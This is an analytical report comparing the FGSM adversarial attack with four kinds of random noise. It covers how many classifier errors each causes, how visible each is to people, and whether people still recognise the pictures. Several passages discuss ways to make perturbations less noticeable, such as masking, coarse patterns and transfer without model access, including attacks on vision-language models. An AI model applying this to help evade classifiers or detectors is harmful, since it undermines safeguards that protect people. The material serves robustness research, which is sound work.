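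The Gaussian noise has a σ of 30 levels, so comparing it with FGSM at ε = 32 is fair. The strength of the speckle noise is unclear because the article gives it as a standard deviation of 0.05 in one place and a variance of 0.3 in another. If brightness is evenly spread, these amount to RMS changes of about 7 and 81 levels. The article doesn't state a density for the salt-and-pepper noise. Anyone using the dataset should measure the changes in the files themselves.

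Olague and colleagues computed the FGSM images using one network, PiCANet. Testing any other network on them measures how well the attack transfers, so the results would usually understate what FGSM can do with full access to that network. The article describes the images and how the team made them, but reports no detection scores.

Moderate random noise alone has little effect on networks that mark conspicuous objects in images. *Can You Spot the Chameleon?* (2020) added uniform noise to the input of four such networks and measured their average precision, a score for how well they separate object from background. Noise between −8 and +8 levels changed the score by less than 0.3 points. Noise between −32 and +32 levels, an RMS change of about 18, lowered it by 2.4 to 3.5 points.

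No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested FGSM and at least three of the four noises on the same classifier. *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (2026), for instance, tests FGSM and PGD, its repeated-step variant, alongside Gaussian noise. The closest match is *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection* (Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues, 2026), which tests FGSM, PGD, Gaussian noise and salt-and-pepper noise on the same strength scale, from 1 to 16. Its network labels every pixel of a street scene as road, person and so on.

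The study tested ways to detect perturbations, so it gives only indirect evidence of the errors they cause. One of its detectors uses only the network's uncertainty about its own output. On a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation of altered from clean pictures, this detector scored 95.7% for FGSM, 62.9% for Gaussian noise and 62.1% for salt-and-pepper noise. So FGSM disturbed the network's output far more than either type of noise over the same range of settings.

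In a second experiment, which used an object detector, the best method that needed only one pass through the network scored 93.9% on a ten-step attack, but 50.2% on Gaussian noise and 51.2% on salt-and-pepper noise. By that measure, the noise had almost no detectable effect on the output.

A network can be wrong without being uncertain, though, and an attack that made it confidently wrong would escape the uncertainty detector. Another computed attack on the street scenes, built up in 60 small steps, scored only 45.0% with that detector. The results support a large gap between FGSM and noise, but they don't measure that gap in mistakes.

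Two studies together allow a rough comparison of error rates on handwritten digits. *Learnable edge detectors can make deep convolutional neural networks more robust* added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.35 to MNIST, and VGG16 then mislabelled 14.8% of the digits and ResNet34 24.0%. Because the pictures are nearly black and white, clipping reduces the RMS change to about 0.35/√2, or 0.25. FGSM with ε = 0.25 made the two classifiers of Goodfellow and colleagues mislabel 89.4% and 99.9% of digits.

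The networks differ, and the older ones may have been more fragile, but that is unlikely to explain all of a gap of at least 65 percentage points. If the study of edge detectors did not clip its noise, the noise was even stronger than FGSM's perturbation, and the comparison favours FGSM more.

For photographs, the closest comparison uses I-FGSM, which repeats the FGSM step. In the tests by Cheng and colleagues, ten steps with ε = 16 levels fooled the attacked networks on at least 99.5% of pictures. The weakest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C has an RMS change of 20 levels. Over all five severities, the RMS change averages about 44 levels after clipping, and ResNet-50's average error was 71%, including the 24% of pictures it mislabelled without noise. A single FGSM step would fool the networks less often than ten steps, so this comparison doesn't measure FGSM's own lead over Gaussian noise.

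FGSM's lead over noise depends on the strength of the perturbation, so no single number of percentage points can describe it. FGSM and noise cause equal error rates when the perturbation is too weak to change any label or strong enough to destroy the picture. For example, CLIP's error rate under Gaussian noise is already 87%, so FGSM could raise it by at most 13 points. At strengths in between, the gap can cover most of the 100-point scale, as it appears to for the digits.

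The more useful measure is how much stronger the noise must be than FGSM's perturbation to cause the same share of errors. In theory, this factor can be as high as 388 for a typical photograph, but it should be lower for real networks. Measuring it directly would require error rates for one-step FGSM at a range of ε and for Gaussian noise at a range of σ, both on the same current classifier. The studies here support a factor well above 1 but don't determine its value.

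### Is there a stable order among the four noises?

In *HOLE*, a study of how networks separate categories internally, Athreya and Rosen (2025) tested all four types of noise on two networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. The second is a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and relates them to one another. Both networks classified the same 200 small photographs from CIFAR-10, 20 from each of ten categories.

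| Noise | Setting | ResNet-50, accuracy | ViT-B/16, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89.5% | 96.0% |
| Gaussian | σ = 0.1 | 63.0% | 91.5% |
| Salt-and-pepper | *p* = 10% | 10.0% | 62.0% |
| Poisson | not given | 10.0% | 89.5% |
| Speckle | not given | 59.0% | 94.5% |

Salt-and-pepper noise appears to cause the most errors by a clear margin, but it was also much stronger than the Gaussian noise. If pixel brightness is evenly spread, salt-and-pepper noise at a density of 10% has an RMS change of about 47 levels, compared with 25.5 for Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1. A density of 3% would have matched the Gaussian noise. The strengths of the Poisson and speckle noise are unknown, so the noises can't be ranked at equal strength from the table.

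Assuming both networks received the same noise, the order of severity differed between them. Gaussian noise was the mildest for ResNet-50, while speckle was the mildest for ViT-B/16. This reversal could be chance, because it depends on only eight of the 200 pictures in one network and six in the other.

The result for Poisson noise is not due to chance. The noise reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 10%, the same as giving one fixed answer for every image, but lowered ViT-B/16's by only 6.5 percentage points. The choice of network mattered more here than the choice between Gaussian and Poisson noise. In ImageNet-C, by contrast, another ResNet-50 made nearly as many errors under Gaussian noise as under shot (Poisson) noise. The architecture is therefore a poor guide to which noise causes more errors, since training and image size differ too.

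*Federated learning with swarm intelligence for efficient and secure medical image analysis* tested a classifier on three collections of medical images with Gaussian, salt-and-pepper and speckle noise. Its results allow a comparison at more closely matched strengths, because salt-and-pepper noise at 3% and Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1 both change pixels by an RMS of 25.5 levels if brightness is evenly spread.

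| Noise | Nominal RMS change | COVID-19 | Monkeypox | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = 0.1 | 25.5 levels | 95.4% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| Salt-and-pepper, 3% | 25.5 levels | 93.4% | 92.8% | 94.7% |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.2 | 51 levels | 93.1% | 92.8% | 94.9% |

At equal nominal strength, salt-and-pepper noise lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 2 points more than Gaussian noise, which had to be about twice as strong to have the same effect. The article's text and table give slightly different ranges, so differences this small call for some caution. The article describes speckle noise only as "low", "medium" or "high", so it can't be compared with the other types at equal strength.

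Dark pictures could explain much of this, since many medical scans have large black areas. On a completely black picture, clipping would reduce the RMS change from Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1 to 18 levels, while 3% salt-and-pepper noise would cause an RMS change of 31 levels. However, the monkeypox pictures, which are presumably photographs of skin, show the same pattern, so darkness may not be the whole explanation.

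On the website screenshots in *VisualPhishNet*, however, Gaussian noise did about as much damage as salt-and-pepper noise with a smaller RMS change. CLIP also made slightly more errors with Gaussian noise than with impulse (salt-and-pepper) noise. The apparent advantage of salt-and-pepper noise in the early ImageNet networks and the medical pictures therefore does not always hold.

Speckle did the least damage to AlexNet and ViT-B/16, but hid three of the four browser icons at an unknown strength. Of the four noises, it has the least evidence at matched strength. The available results support no fixed order among the noises, so any claim that one causes the most errors has to specify the classifier, the pictures and the RMS change after clipping.

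## Which changes do people notice, and which stop them recognising the picture?

People notice a change to a picture at one strength and stop recognising the picture at a higher one. For Gaussian noise, these two strengths are far apart. An RMS change of about 6 levels can be almost invisible, while people in one experiment could still tell dog breeds apart at a σ of 100 levels. Most of the noise in the tests so far falls within this range, so it is easy to see but leaves the picture recognisable.

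### Why the same change can be obvious or invisible

How easily people see a pattern depends partly on how fine it is. Researchers measure this by showing a viewer stripes and lowering the contrast until the viewer can't see them. They describe the fineness of the stripes in cycles per degree, the number of light-dark pairs in one degree of the visual field, which is about the width of a little finger at arm's length. Contrast sensitivity is highest at a few cycles per degree, is lower for broad, gradual changes, and drops to zero at around 50 or 60 cycles per degree.

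On a monitor with pixels 0.25 mm wide, seen from 60 cm, one degree covers about 42 pixels. The finest possible pattern, alternating light and dark pixels, therefore has 21 cycles per degree, well above the range people see best. From twice the distance it has 42 and is hard to see. If a researcher enlarges a small test picture threefold on the same screen to inspect it from 60 cm, the pattern has 7 cycles per degree and the noise becomes much easier to see.

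Viewing a picture from a distance doesn't hide noise completely, because independent random values also produce some coarser variation. With a σ of 20 levels, the averages of neighbouring 4-by-4-pixel blocks still vary by about 5 levels.

The picture can also hide noise, an effect called masking. Noise that is obvious in a clear sky may be invisible in foliage, where neighbouring pixels already differ by far more than the noise adds. Gaussian noise and FGSM change flat and textured areas equally, so people tend to notice them first in skies, walls and plain backgrounds. An icon with large areas of a single colour hides very little noise.

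The visibility of a change also depends on the pixel's brightness, because over much of its range the eye responds to relative differences in light. On a typical screen, light output rises roughly with the pixel value to the power of 2.2. Adding ten levels therefore increases the light from a pixel at level 200 by about 11%, but from one at level 50 by about 49%. Poisson and speckle noise change dark pixels less than bright ones, so they should be somewhat less visible than Gaussian noise with the same RMS change.

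### How viewers rated the noises

Image-quality researchers have collected ratings for several of these noises. TID2013 is the most useful collection here because it matches the strengths of the different noises. In *Image database TID2013* (2015), Ponomarenko, Jin and colleagues describe altering 25 pictures in 24 ways, including Gaussian, impulse (salt-and-pepper) and multiplicative (speckle) noise. For nearly every combination of picture and distortion, they adjusted the strength until the PSNR was close to 33, 30, 27, 24 or 21 dB, which correspond to RMS changes of about 6, 8, 11, 16 and 23 levels. They added the weakest setting because critics said an earlier version lacked pictures with almost invisible distortions.

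Viewers saw two altered versions of a picture above the original and chose the one that differed less from it. Each version appeared in nine comparisons per session and earned a point each time it was chosen, so its average score lies between 0 and 9. The researchers ran 971 sessions, mostly with students, in five countries. Each session covered one picture and took about 17 minutes.

Ponomarenko and colleagues plot the average score for each distortion in a chart. Copies of the database, such as Hugging Face's *TID2013 Image Quality Assessment Dataset*, include the individual scores. The table shows the scores for the first of the 25 pictures. It also includes three other kinds of noise, which show the effects of fineness and masking. A higher score means viewers found the version closer to the original.

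| Noise | 33 dB | 30 dB | 27 dB | 24 dB | 21 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 5.51 | 5.57 | 4.94 | 4.38 | 3.86 |
| Impulse | 4.00 | 3.89 | 3.73 | 3.49 | 2.94 |
| Multiplicative | 5.94 | 5.47 | 5.08 | 4.53 | 3.94 |
| Spatially correlated (coarse grain) | 4.77 | 4.27 | 3.70 | 3.19 | 2.71 |
| High-frequency (very fine grain) | 5.92 | 5.70 | 5.08 | 4.14 | 3.14 |
| Masked (less visible against the picture) | 5.97 | 5.76 | 5.27 | 5.24 | 4.71 |

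The copy lists the scores without labels, so the table is based on the assumption that they follow the database's numbering. *Dataset Preparation*, part of the documentation for the IQA-PyTorch software package, confirms this for the first value.

Impulse noise scored 0.9 to 1.7 points below Gaussian noise at every strength. At 33 dB, the weakest setting, it scored about as low as Gaussian noise at 21 to 24 dB, where the RMS change to the picture is roughly three to four times as large. This is probably because impulse noise concentrates its change in a few pixels. If brightness is evenly spread, impulse noise at 33 dB alters only about 900 of the picture's 590,000 values, but each one jumps to black or white and stands out as a dot. Gaussian noise with the same RMS change moves most values by less than 6 levels.

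Gaussian and multiplicative noise received nearly the same scores. Multiplicative noise was ahead at four of the five strengths, as the argument about brightness predicts, but mostly by less than 0.2 points. The database's page, *TAMPERE IMAGE DATABASE 2013 TID2013, version 1.0*, gives a mean squared error of 0.018 per score, a typical error of about 0.13 points, so differences this small mean little. Neither TID2013 nor the next database includes Poisson noise. It depends on brightness more than Gaussian noise does and less than multiplicative noise does, so it would probably have scored about the same.

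These results come from one picture, and a picture with more texture or darker areas could give different gaps. The scores also don't measure visibility on an absolute scale. Ponomarenko and colleagues paired versions of similar quality in the later rounds of comparisons, as in a chess tournament. A slightly better version can win many of those close comparisons, and two versions that differ a lot may never be compared. Mikhailiuk, Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2018), in *Psychometric scaling of TID2013 dataset*, point out that averaging such votes differs from the usual analysis, which estimates positions on a common scale from all the paired choices. The order of two noises at the same PSNR is therefore more trustworthy than the exact gap between their scores.

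KADID-10k, a larger database, can't be used to rank the noises, because its creators matched the strengths of the distortions by appearance. Lin, Hosu and Saupe (2020), in *DeepFL-IQA*, applied 25 distortions at five strength levels to 81 pictures. They set the levels by hand on a small sample so that perceived quality would fall evenly from excellent to bad. If they had succeeded perfectly, all the noises would have the same rating at each level, whatever their RMS changes.

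KADID-10k has the clearer scale. Its 2,209 online workers compared altered pictures with the originals and rated each change from 5 to 1, with 30 ratings per picture. A 5 meant they couldn't see the change, a 4 meant they saw it but didn't mind it, and 3 down to 1 meant it was increasingly annoying. For the first picture, in a copy of the data on Hugging Face, Gaussian noise averaged 4.03, 3.27, 2.67, 2.27 and 2.37 from the weakest to the strongest setting. Impulse noise averaged 3.67 and 2.87 at the two weakest. So people could see the mildest Gaussian noise but didn't mind it, and they rated impulse noise worse even though the researchers had tried to make the settings look equally good.

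For both databases, viewers judged the altered pictures with the original on the screen. This is the right way to test Gilmer and colleagues' stricter condition, that nobody can detect the change even in a direct comparison. But it overstates what people notice in everyday use, where they have only the altered picture and perhaps a memory of the original.

Neither database includes FGSM, and no study seems to have had viewers rate it alongside the four noises at equal RMS change, so its visibility has to be estimated from similar patterns. With ε = 8, it has the same RMS change as noise at 30 dB. It has no outliers, so it should look much better than impulse noise. If the signs of neighbouring changes are mostly unrelated, it looks like fine grain and should score about as well as Gaussian or high-frequency noise. But the gradient can also give groups of neighbouring pixels the same sign,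 which produces coarser patches like those that considerably lowered the scores of spatially correlated noise. Viewers probably notice FGSM about as easily as Gaussian noise of equal RMS size, in which case FGSM's advantage comes from needing a much smaller change to cause an error.

### How well the usual measures predict what people see

PSNR, and with it the RMS change and L₂, can't explain the differences within a column of the table, because all the entries in a column have nearly the same PSNR. Impulse noise is worst by L∞ at every strength, but viewers scored it lowest only at 33 and 30 dB. At the three stronger settings, they scored the coarse grain lower. L∞ fails more clearly for a uniform shift in brightness, another of the distortions in TID2013, which scored 4.19 on the same picture at 21 dB. If all values moved equally, each moved by about 23 levels. Viewers clearly preferred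 Gaussian noise at 33 dB, which scored 5.51, even though its largest change is typically about 28 levels, because only a few values moved that far.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) tries to come closer to human vision. It compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two pictures within small windows and averages the results, with 1 meaning that the pictures are identical. For independent noise that doesn't shift the average brightness, the formula reduces to

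$$\text{SSIM} \approx \frac{2\sigma_x^2 + c}{2\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_n^2 + c}, \qquad c = (0.03 \times 255)^2 \approx 58.5$$

where $\sigma_x$ is the standard deviation of the original pixels in the window and $\sigma_n$ is that of the noise. The constant $c$ prevents division by zero in flat areas. With $\sigma_n$ = 8 levels, SSIM is about 0.48 in a completely flat area and about 0.98 in a textured one with $\sigma_x$ = 40. The formula therefore includes a form of masking, which PSNR lacks.

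SSIM has no separate penalty for a few conspicuous dots, though. In a flat mid-grey area, impulse noise with an RMS change of 8 levels barely changes most windows, and the average SSIM is roughly 0.84 with the standard window. Impulse noise would therefore get a much better SSIM score than Gaussian noise of the same RMS size, but the viewers in the table ranked Gaussian noise as the milder of the two.

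Ponomarenko and colleagues compared 28 measures with their viewers' scores. The next table gives the rank correlations for four of them, where 1 means the measure and the viewers put the pictures in the same order and 0 means no relation. Multi-scale SSIM repeats the comparison on successively smaller copies of the picture, and PSNR-HVS adjusts PSNR for contrast sensitivity.

| Measure | Noise and similar distortions | All 24 distortions | Worst-rated third | Best-rated third |
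|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| SSIM | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Multi-scale SSIM | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| PSNR-HVS | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.05 |

PSNR did slightly better than SSIM on the noise group, so the RMS change, from which PSNR is calculated, is a reasonable first measure for this comparison. Adjusting PSNR for contrast sensitivity improved its results further. In KADID-10k, SSIM had the lowest correlation with human ratings of the eleven measures that compare a picture with its original, at 0.72. The highest was 0.88.

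The last column matters most for an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed, and every measure in the table does badly there. Part of the drop is statistical, because correlations shrink when the scores cover a narrower range. Ponomarenko and colleagues also suggest that many of these distortions were practically invisible, so viewers were choosing at random. If so, a difference of a few decibels among very mild perturbations is a poor guide to which one people would notice.

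Impulse noise is difficult even for a detailed model of vision. HDR-VDP, a program that simulates the eye's response to predict visible differences, did well on Gaussian noise in the predecessor of TID2013, with a rank correlation of magnitude 0.84. For impulse noise, HDR-VDP's *Comparison of quality metric* reports a magnitude of 0.67.

### When people stop recognising the picture

Quality ratings don't measure whether people can recognise a picture, and testing that requires asking them what they see. Ponomarenko and colleagues suspect that viewers of the worst pictures cared less about quality than about whether they could still make out the content, and they call for separate studies of that ability.

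In *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, Dodge and Karam (2017) asked 15 people recruited online to sort photographs of dogs into ten breeds. The researchers chose dogs to make the task difficult. Participants first studied 25 training pictures of each breed and could look at them again while answering. They classified 92.9% of clean pictures correctly, after the researchers excluded one person for scoring 8%. They spent a median of 6 seconds on each clean picture, so the experiment measures careful looking rather than recognition at a glance.

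Dodge and Karam tested Gaussian noise at five strengths, with σ from 40 to 200 levels. They went that high because people in a preliminary test were still highly accurate at a σ of 100, which is slightly more than the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. If brightness is evenly spread, noise with a σ of 100 has an RMS change of about 77 levels after clipping, more than 13 times the change at the weakest setting in TID2013.

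The researchers compared the participants with three networks, VGG16, Inception v3 and ResNet-50. People and networks did about equally well on clean pictures, but people did much better on noisy ones, even after the networks had extra training on noise. At high noise levels, networks without this training put nearly all pictures into one or two breeds, and the errors of people and networks showed little correlation. Blur reduced people's accuracy faster than noise did, but the networks handled blur better than noise.

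The testing procedure inflates the accuracies. Each picture first appeared with the strongest noise. If the answer was right, the researchers counted the picture as recognised at all weaker noise levels too. If it was wrong, they showed the picture again later with less noise. Someone guessing at random among ten breeds would get credit for about 41% of pictures by the weakest noise level, with five guesses at each. The networks went through the same procedure, but a network that always answers with the same breed gains nothing from another try. People could also have inferred from a picture's return that their earlier answer was wrong. Their advantage is unlikely to explain the whole gap between people and networks, because it is smallest at the strongest noise, where everyone has had only one try.

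Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) reached a similar conclusion in a much larger study, *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. They collected about 83,000 answers from people under controlled conditions and compared them with those of ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet. People were more robust than the networks to nearly all of the twelve kinds of image degradation. The mistakes of people and networks differed more as the signal became weaker.

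All these networks use designs from 2014 and 2015, so the studies don't show whether people still beat the best classifiers on noisy pictures. CLIP's error rate of 87.0% under Gaussian noise suggests that at least one later model still did worse than people, but CLIP had to choose among 1,000 categories, while the participants in Dodge and Karam's study chose among ten.

There is less evidence about the other noises. Salt-and-pepper noise is easy to see, but at moderate densities it shouldn't harm recognition much, because it leaves most pixels unchanged. At the 21 dB setting in TID2013, about 93% of pixels would be untouched. Ponomarenko and colleagues include impulse noise among the distortions that test people's ability to filter out noise mentally and restore the picture. People are less able to do this with small pictures. In an icon 24 pixels wide, a few dots can cover the only detail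 that distinguishes it from another icon, which may be why Yu and colleagues, judging by eye, found no useful middle range for this noise.

### Can a computed perturbation mislead people as well?

An FGSM perturbation should look like meaningless grain to a person, because its signs come from a network's gradient and not from anything in the eye. But perturbations often transfer between networks, and the human visual system can be treated as another classifier whose internals the attacker doesn't know, so perturbations might transfer to people too.

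Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this idea in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They adapted the first stage of networks with known weights to imitate early human visual processing, computed perturbations on those networks, and selected the perturbations that transferred strongly to other networks. The resulting pictures influenced the answers of people who saw them only briefly. The time limit matters because it gives viewers no chance to check their first impression. An ordinary FGSM perturbation is computed in one step on a single network and has none of the features meant to make these perturbations work on people.

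*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman et al., 2023) reports that perturbations small enough for a viewer to dismiss as a harmless imaging artefact can still sway people's choices. Its eleven authors include all seven researchers from the 2018 study, so it is not an independent replication. Influence is also a weaker claim than misrecognition. A perturbation can slightly increase the share of people who say that an elephant looks more like a clock than another picture does, without anyone mistaking the elephant for a clock.

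Other experiments tested whether people can work out which label the machine chose. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found signs that they can, first with patterns that mean nothing to people and then with altered handwritten digits. In those digits, the attack had changed as many as 14% of the pixels, often in conspicuous places. A further experiment used an attack that changes only about 2% of the pixels, near the edge of a photograph, and makes a network label a daisy "jaguar". These perturbations are local and easy to see, whereas FGSM adds a faint grain across the whole image. A viewer who guesses the machine's label may also still recognise the daisy.

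*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes even that much agreement between people and networks, finding it weak, with large differences between participants and between pictures. The remaining agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour, helped by the short list of possible answers. Five further experiments varied the choice of pictures, the answers on offer, the attack and the network's training data. Once the researchers controlled for these factors, agreement fell almost to chance. People seldom chose the networks' label, even when several networks gave it with high confidence.

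This doesn't contradict the two studies from Google. A perturbation can slightly shift people's hurried choices even though they hardly ever agree with the network when asked to name the picture. The effect on people is too small to count against FGSM in the comparison with noise. At the low strengths an attacker would use, viewers should recognise an FGSM picture about as well as one with Gaussian noise of the same RMS size.

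### Attacks that take human vision into account

*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) attacked vision-language models with PGD, confining the perturbation to either coarse or fine patterns. With ε = 8 levels and 400 samples, the two versions worked almost equally well, reaching 79.0% and 82.3% on one measure of success and 95.5% and 94.8% on the other. Attackers can therefore use whichever patterns people see least well without losing much of the effect. Random noise limited to coarse or fine patterns also disturbed the models to a similar degree.

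Coarse patterns may help an attack fool other networks, but they can also be easier to see. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) describes a method that changes a picture through the decoder of a generative model, a network that builds pictures from compact codes. In 100 test pictures, its perturbations had less fine detail than those of attacks that change pixels directly. The researchers link this to the attack's success on networks it wasn't computed on. Very gradual shading can be hard to see, but somewhat finer blotches fall into the range where the eye is most sensitive. In the TID2013 ratings, the coarse-grained noise was rated worse than Gaussian noise at every strength, and worse than even impulse noise at 27 dB and below.

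Masking is another way to hide a perturbation. *Robustness as Architecture* (2025) mentions a 2022 attack by Korhonen and You on programs that rate image quality. The attack uses a Sobel filter, which finds sharp changes in brightness, to confine the perturbation to textured areas.

The TID2013 scores give a rough idea of how much this can gain. On the first picture, masked noise at 21 dB scored 4.71, about the same as Gaussian noise would at 26 dB, so masking allowed an RMS change about 1.7 times as large for the same rating. Part of that gain is lost because fewer pixels contribute to the attack. For a classifier that weights all pixel values equally, an attack confined to half of them has only 71% of the full effect at the same RMS change. The net gain would then be a factor of about 1.2, whereas choosing the right signs gains a factor of up to 388.

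## Why can Gaussian noise be the milder choice, and when is it not?

"Milder" can mean that people notice a change less, that they can still recognise the picture, or that the classifier makes fewer errors. Someone trying to fool a classifier wants a change that people hardly notice but causes many errors. Yu and colleagues preferred Gaussian noise to the other random noises because the icons still looked right, which is mildness in the first two senses. Gaussian noise is milder than FGSM mainly because it causes fewer errors.

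### Visibility, recognition and classifier errors

At equal PSNR, viewers rated Gaussian noise well above salt-and-pepper noise and about level with speckle. In *DistortBench* (2026), three annotators tried to identify the distortion in 256 altered pictures covering 27 types of distortion. When at least two agreed, they were right about speckle in 5 of 5 pictures, salt-and-pepper noise in 3 of 6, and white noise, which is usually Gaussian, in 6 of 16. Gaussian noise may therefore look less distinctive, but these samples are tiny, and people can notice noise without being able to name it.

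Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, showed pictures for 200 milliseconds each to 7,718 online participants, who chose among 16 categories. They measured each corruption by how much visual information it destroyed, from 0 for the original to 1 when nothing was left to see. At equal loss of information, people's accuracy did not differ significantly between Gaussian, Poisson, salt-and-pepper and uniform noise, so the evidence on recognition doesn't favour Gaussian noise. The study didn't test speckle. Equal loss of information also isn't the same as equal RMS change, so accuracy could still differ at equal RMS change.

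At noise strengths where the loss exceeded 0.8, the networks made more errors under Gaussian noise than under uniform noise. People did about equally well with both.

| Gaussian noise compared with | Less visible at equal RMS change? | Less harmful to human recognition? | Fewer classifier errors at equal RMS change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt-and-pepper | Yes | No clear difference | Depends on classifier and pictures |
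| Poisson | Probably about equal | No clear difference | Depends on classifier and pictures |
| Speckle | About equal | No direct test | Depends on classifier and pictures |
| FGSM | Probably about equal | Probably about equal | Yes, by a wide margin |

FGSM looks milder in practice because it needs a much smaller change to cause an error, but it loses that advantage when ε is large. *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates* (2025) measured FGSM pictures with LPIPS, a neural-network estimate of how different two pictures look, where identical pictures score 0. At ε = 0.1 (25.5 levels out of 255, if pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1), one picture scored 0.57, which the paper considers a significant loss of quality.

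### Does Gaussian noise spread the change more evenly?

Gaussian noise looks better possibly because it changes nearly every value a little. With σ = 20 levels, 99.7% of the values move by no more than 60 levels. Salt-and-pepper noise with the same RMS change leaves about 98% of the values unchanged and moves the rest by 128 levels on average. That average is the same at any brightness, because a replaced value $u$ either falls by $u$ or rises by $1-u$, and the mean of the two is ½.

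The RMS change squares each difference, so a few large changes can count as much as many small ones. The 1.8% of values that change most contribute about 13% of the total squared change in Gaussian noise and all of it in salt-and-pepper noise.

Poisson and speckle noise are uneven in another way, since they change bright areas more than dark ones. With speckle at the same overall strength, the noise in white areas has a standard deviation of about 35 levels, while black areas don't change. The table assumes evenly spread brightness and leaves out clipping.

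| Noise, all with an RMS change of 20 levels | Values that move by more than 60 levels | Share of squared change in the darkest quarter | Share in the brightest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.3% | 25% | 25% |
| Poisson | 0.8% | 6% | 44% |
| Salt-and-pepper | 1.4% | 30% | 30% |
| Speckle | 1.4% | 2% | 58% |

The even spread of Gaussian noise probably explains why it looks better than salt-and-pepper noise, whose isolated dots stand out. Evenness gives it little advantage over speckle, which viewers rated about as highly despite its uneven spread. *A Comparison for Anti-noise Robustness of Deep Learning Classification Methods* (2021) also describes speckled pictures as similar to those with Gaussian noise. Speckle puts most of its change in bright areas, where the eye is less sensitive to a given change in pixel level. Evenness also gives Gaussian noise no advantage over FGSM, which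 changes every value by exactly ε.

Strong Gaussian noise becomes less even because clipping turns many values completely black or white. If brightness is evenly spread, clipping affects about 6% of values at σ = 20 and 31% at σ = 100. *SATBench* (2022), a comparison of people and networks, avoided the problem by lowering each picture's contrast to 20% before adding noise. In a separate test, the lower contrast had no significant effect on people's accuracy.

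### Is Gaussian noise easier to adjust?

Yu and colleagues could gradually raise σ, the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise, until the detector failed. They found salt-and-pepper and Poisson noise harder to control, because small changes to the settings seemed to alter the icons drastically. If this sensitivity comes from the noise types themselves, it is a practical reason to prefer Gaussian noise.

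For Poisson noise, a coding error is the more likely cause of the reported drastic effect. The two reported settings, λ = 100 and λ = 500, are far apart, and real Poisson noise changes smoothly between them. In a picture with evenly spread brightness, lowering λ from 500 to 450 raises the RMS change only from about 8.1 to 8.5 levels. But the strange colours in the experiment suggest that the program added the random counts to the pixel values and started again from zero after 255. A typical value would then darken by 12 levels at λ = 500 and by 62 at λ = 450, so a modest change in λ would have the drastic effect described.

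The difficulty is partly real for salt-and-pepper noise. At density $p$, its RMS change is about 147√$p$ levels if brightness is evenly spread, so it rises most steeply at low densities. The first 1% of density adds about 15 levels, and the second adds only 6. Someone who starts at 5% is already adding 33 levels, more than the Gaussian noise that hid Chrome.

Small icons also limit how finely salt-and-pepper noise can be adjusted. An icon of 24 by 24 pixels has 1,728 values, and changing one of them by 128 levels produces an RMS change of about 3 levels. Gaussian noise with σ = 4, which hid the Opera icon, is therefore equivalent to altering only one or two values. At such low strengths, fine adjustment is impossible, and the effect depends heavily on which values the noise hits. At the equivalent of σ = 20, salt-and-pepper noise alters about 32 values, so one more or less makes little difference.

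Shen and colleagues found a similar problem with photographs. They picked random settings from each noise's full range and measured how much of the scale of visual change the resulting pictures covered. Gaussian noise covered 87% of it, salt-and-pepper noise 64% and Poisson noise 59%, with gaps at the mild end. They attribute this to an exponential relationship between the setting and the amount of noise. The formulas in the earlier conversion give square roots instead, but with these, evenly spaced settings also cover the scale poorly.

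The remedy is to choose an RMS change first and calculate σ, λ, $p$ or $s$ from it. All four noises can then increase in equal steps, except on very small pictures. Gaussian noise is more convenient because σ already sets the RMS change directly.

### Does it help that noise needs no access to the classifier?

Computing FGSM requires the classifier's gradient or a good substitute, while Gaussian noise requires neither the classifier nor its training data. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a system's internals are hard to access, but assume that whoever computes the perturbation at least has the same training data. That assumption is generous in their scenario, where a user wants to hide icons from malware and will probably never see its detector.

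Like Gaussian noise, the other three noises don't require access to the classifier's internals. Hosseini and colleagues fooled Google's service with both salt-and-pepper and Gaussian noise, without knowing anything about its network. Lack of such access is therefore a reason to choose random noise over FGSM, but it doesn't favour Gaussian noise over the other three.

Lacking access to the model also makes it harder to keep the noise mild. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out that Gaussian noise pushes equally in all directions, while a computed perturbation follows the directions to which the model is sensitive. Someone without access must therefore use stronger noise, and doesn't know how much is enough. Yu and colleagues found their settings by testing on their own detector, which missed the Opera icon at σ = 4 but the Chrome icon only at σ = 25. A user who couldn't run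 such tests might apply σ = 25 to every icon, over six times what Opera needed.

### Pictures and classifiers for which the claim fails

On dark pictures, Gaussian noise can be more visible than Poisson or speckle noise. For example, a night scene might have 90% of its values at 5% brightness and the rest, around a street lamp, at 90%. Gaussian noise with σ = 20 adds 20 levels of noise everywhere, before clipping. In the dark part, Poisson noise with λ = 81 adds about 6 levels, and speckle noise with $s$ = 0.136 adds only 2.

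Those settings match the RMS change of Gaussian noise in a picture with evenly spread brightness, but they produce only about half as much change in the night scene. Speckle needs an $s$ of about 0.27 to match Gaussian noise there. The speckle noise is then 62 levels around the lamp and fewer than 4 in the dark. It would be milder than Gaussian noise if the object to recognise is a parked car in the shadows, and harsher if it is a sign under the lamp.

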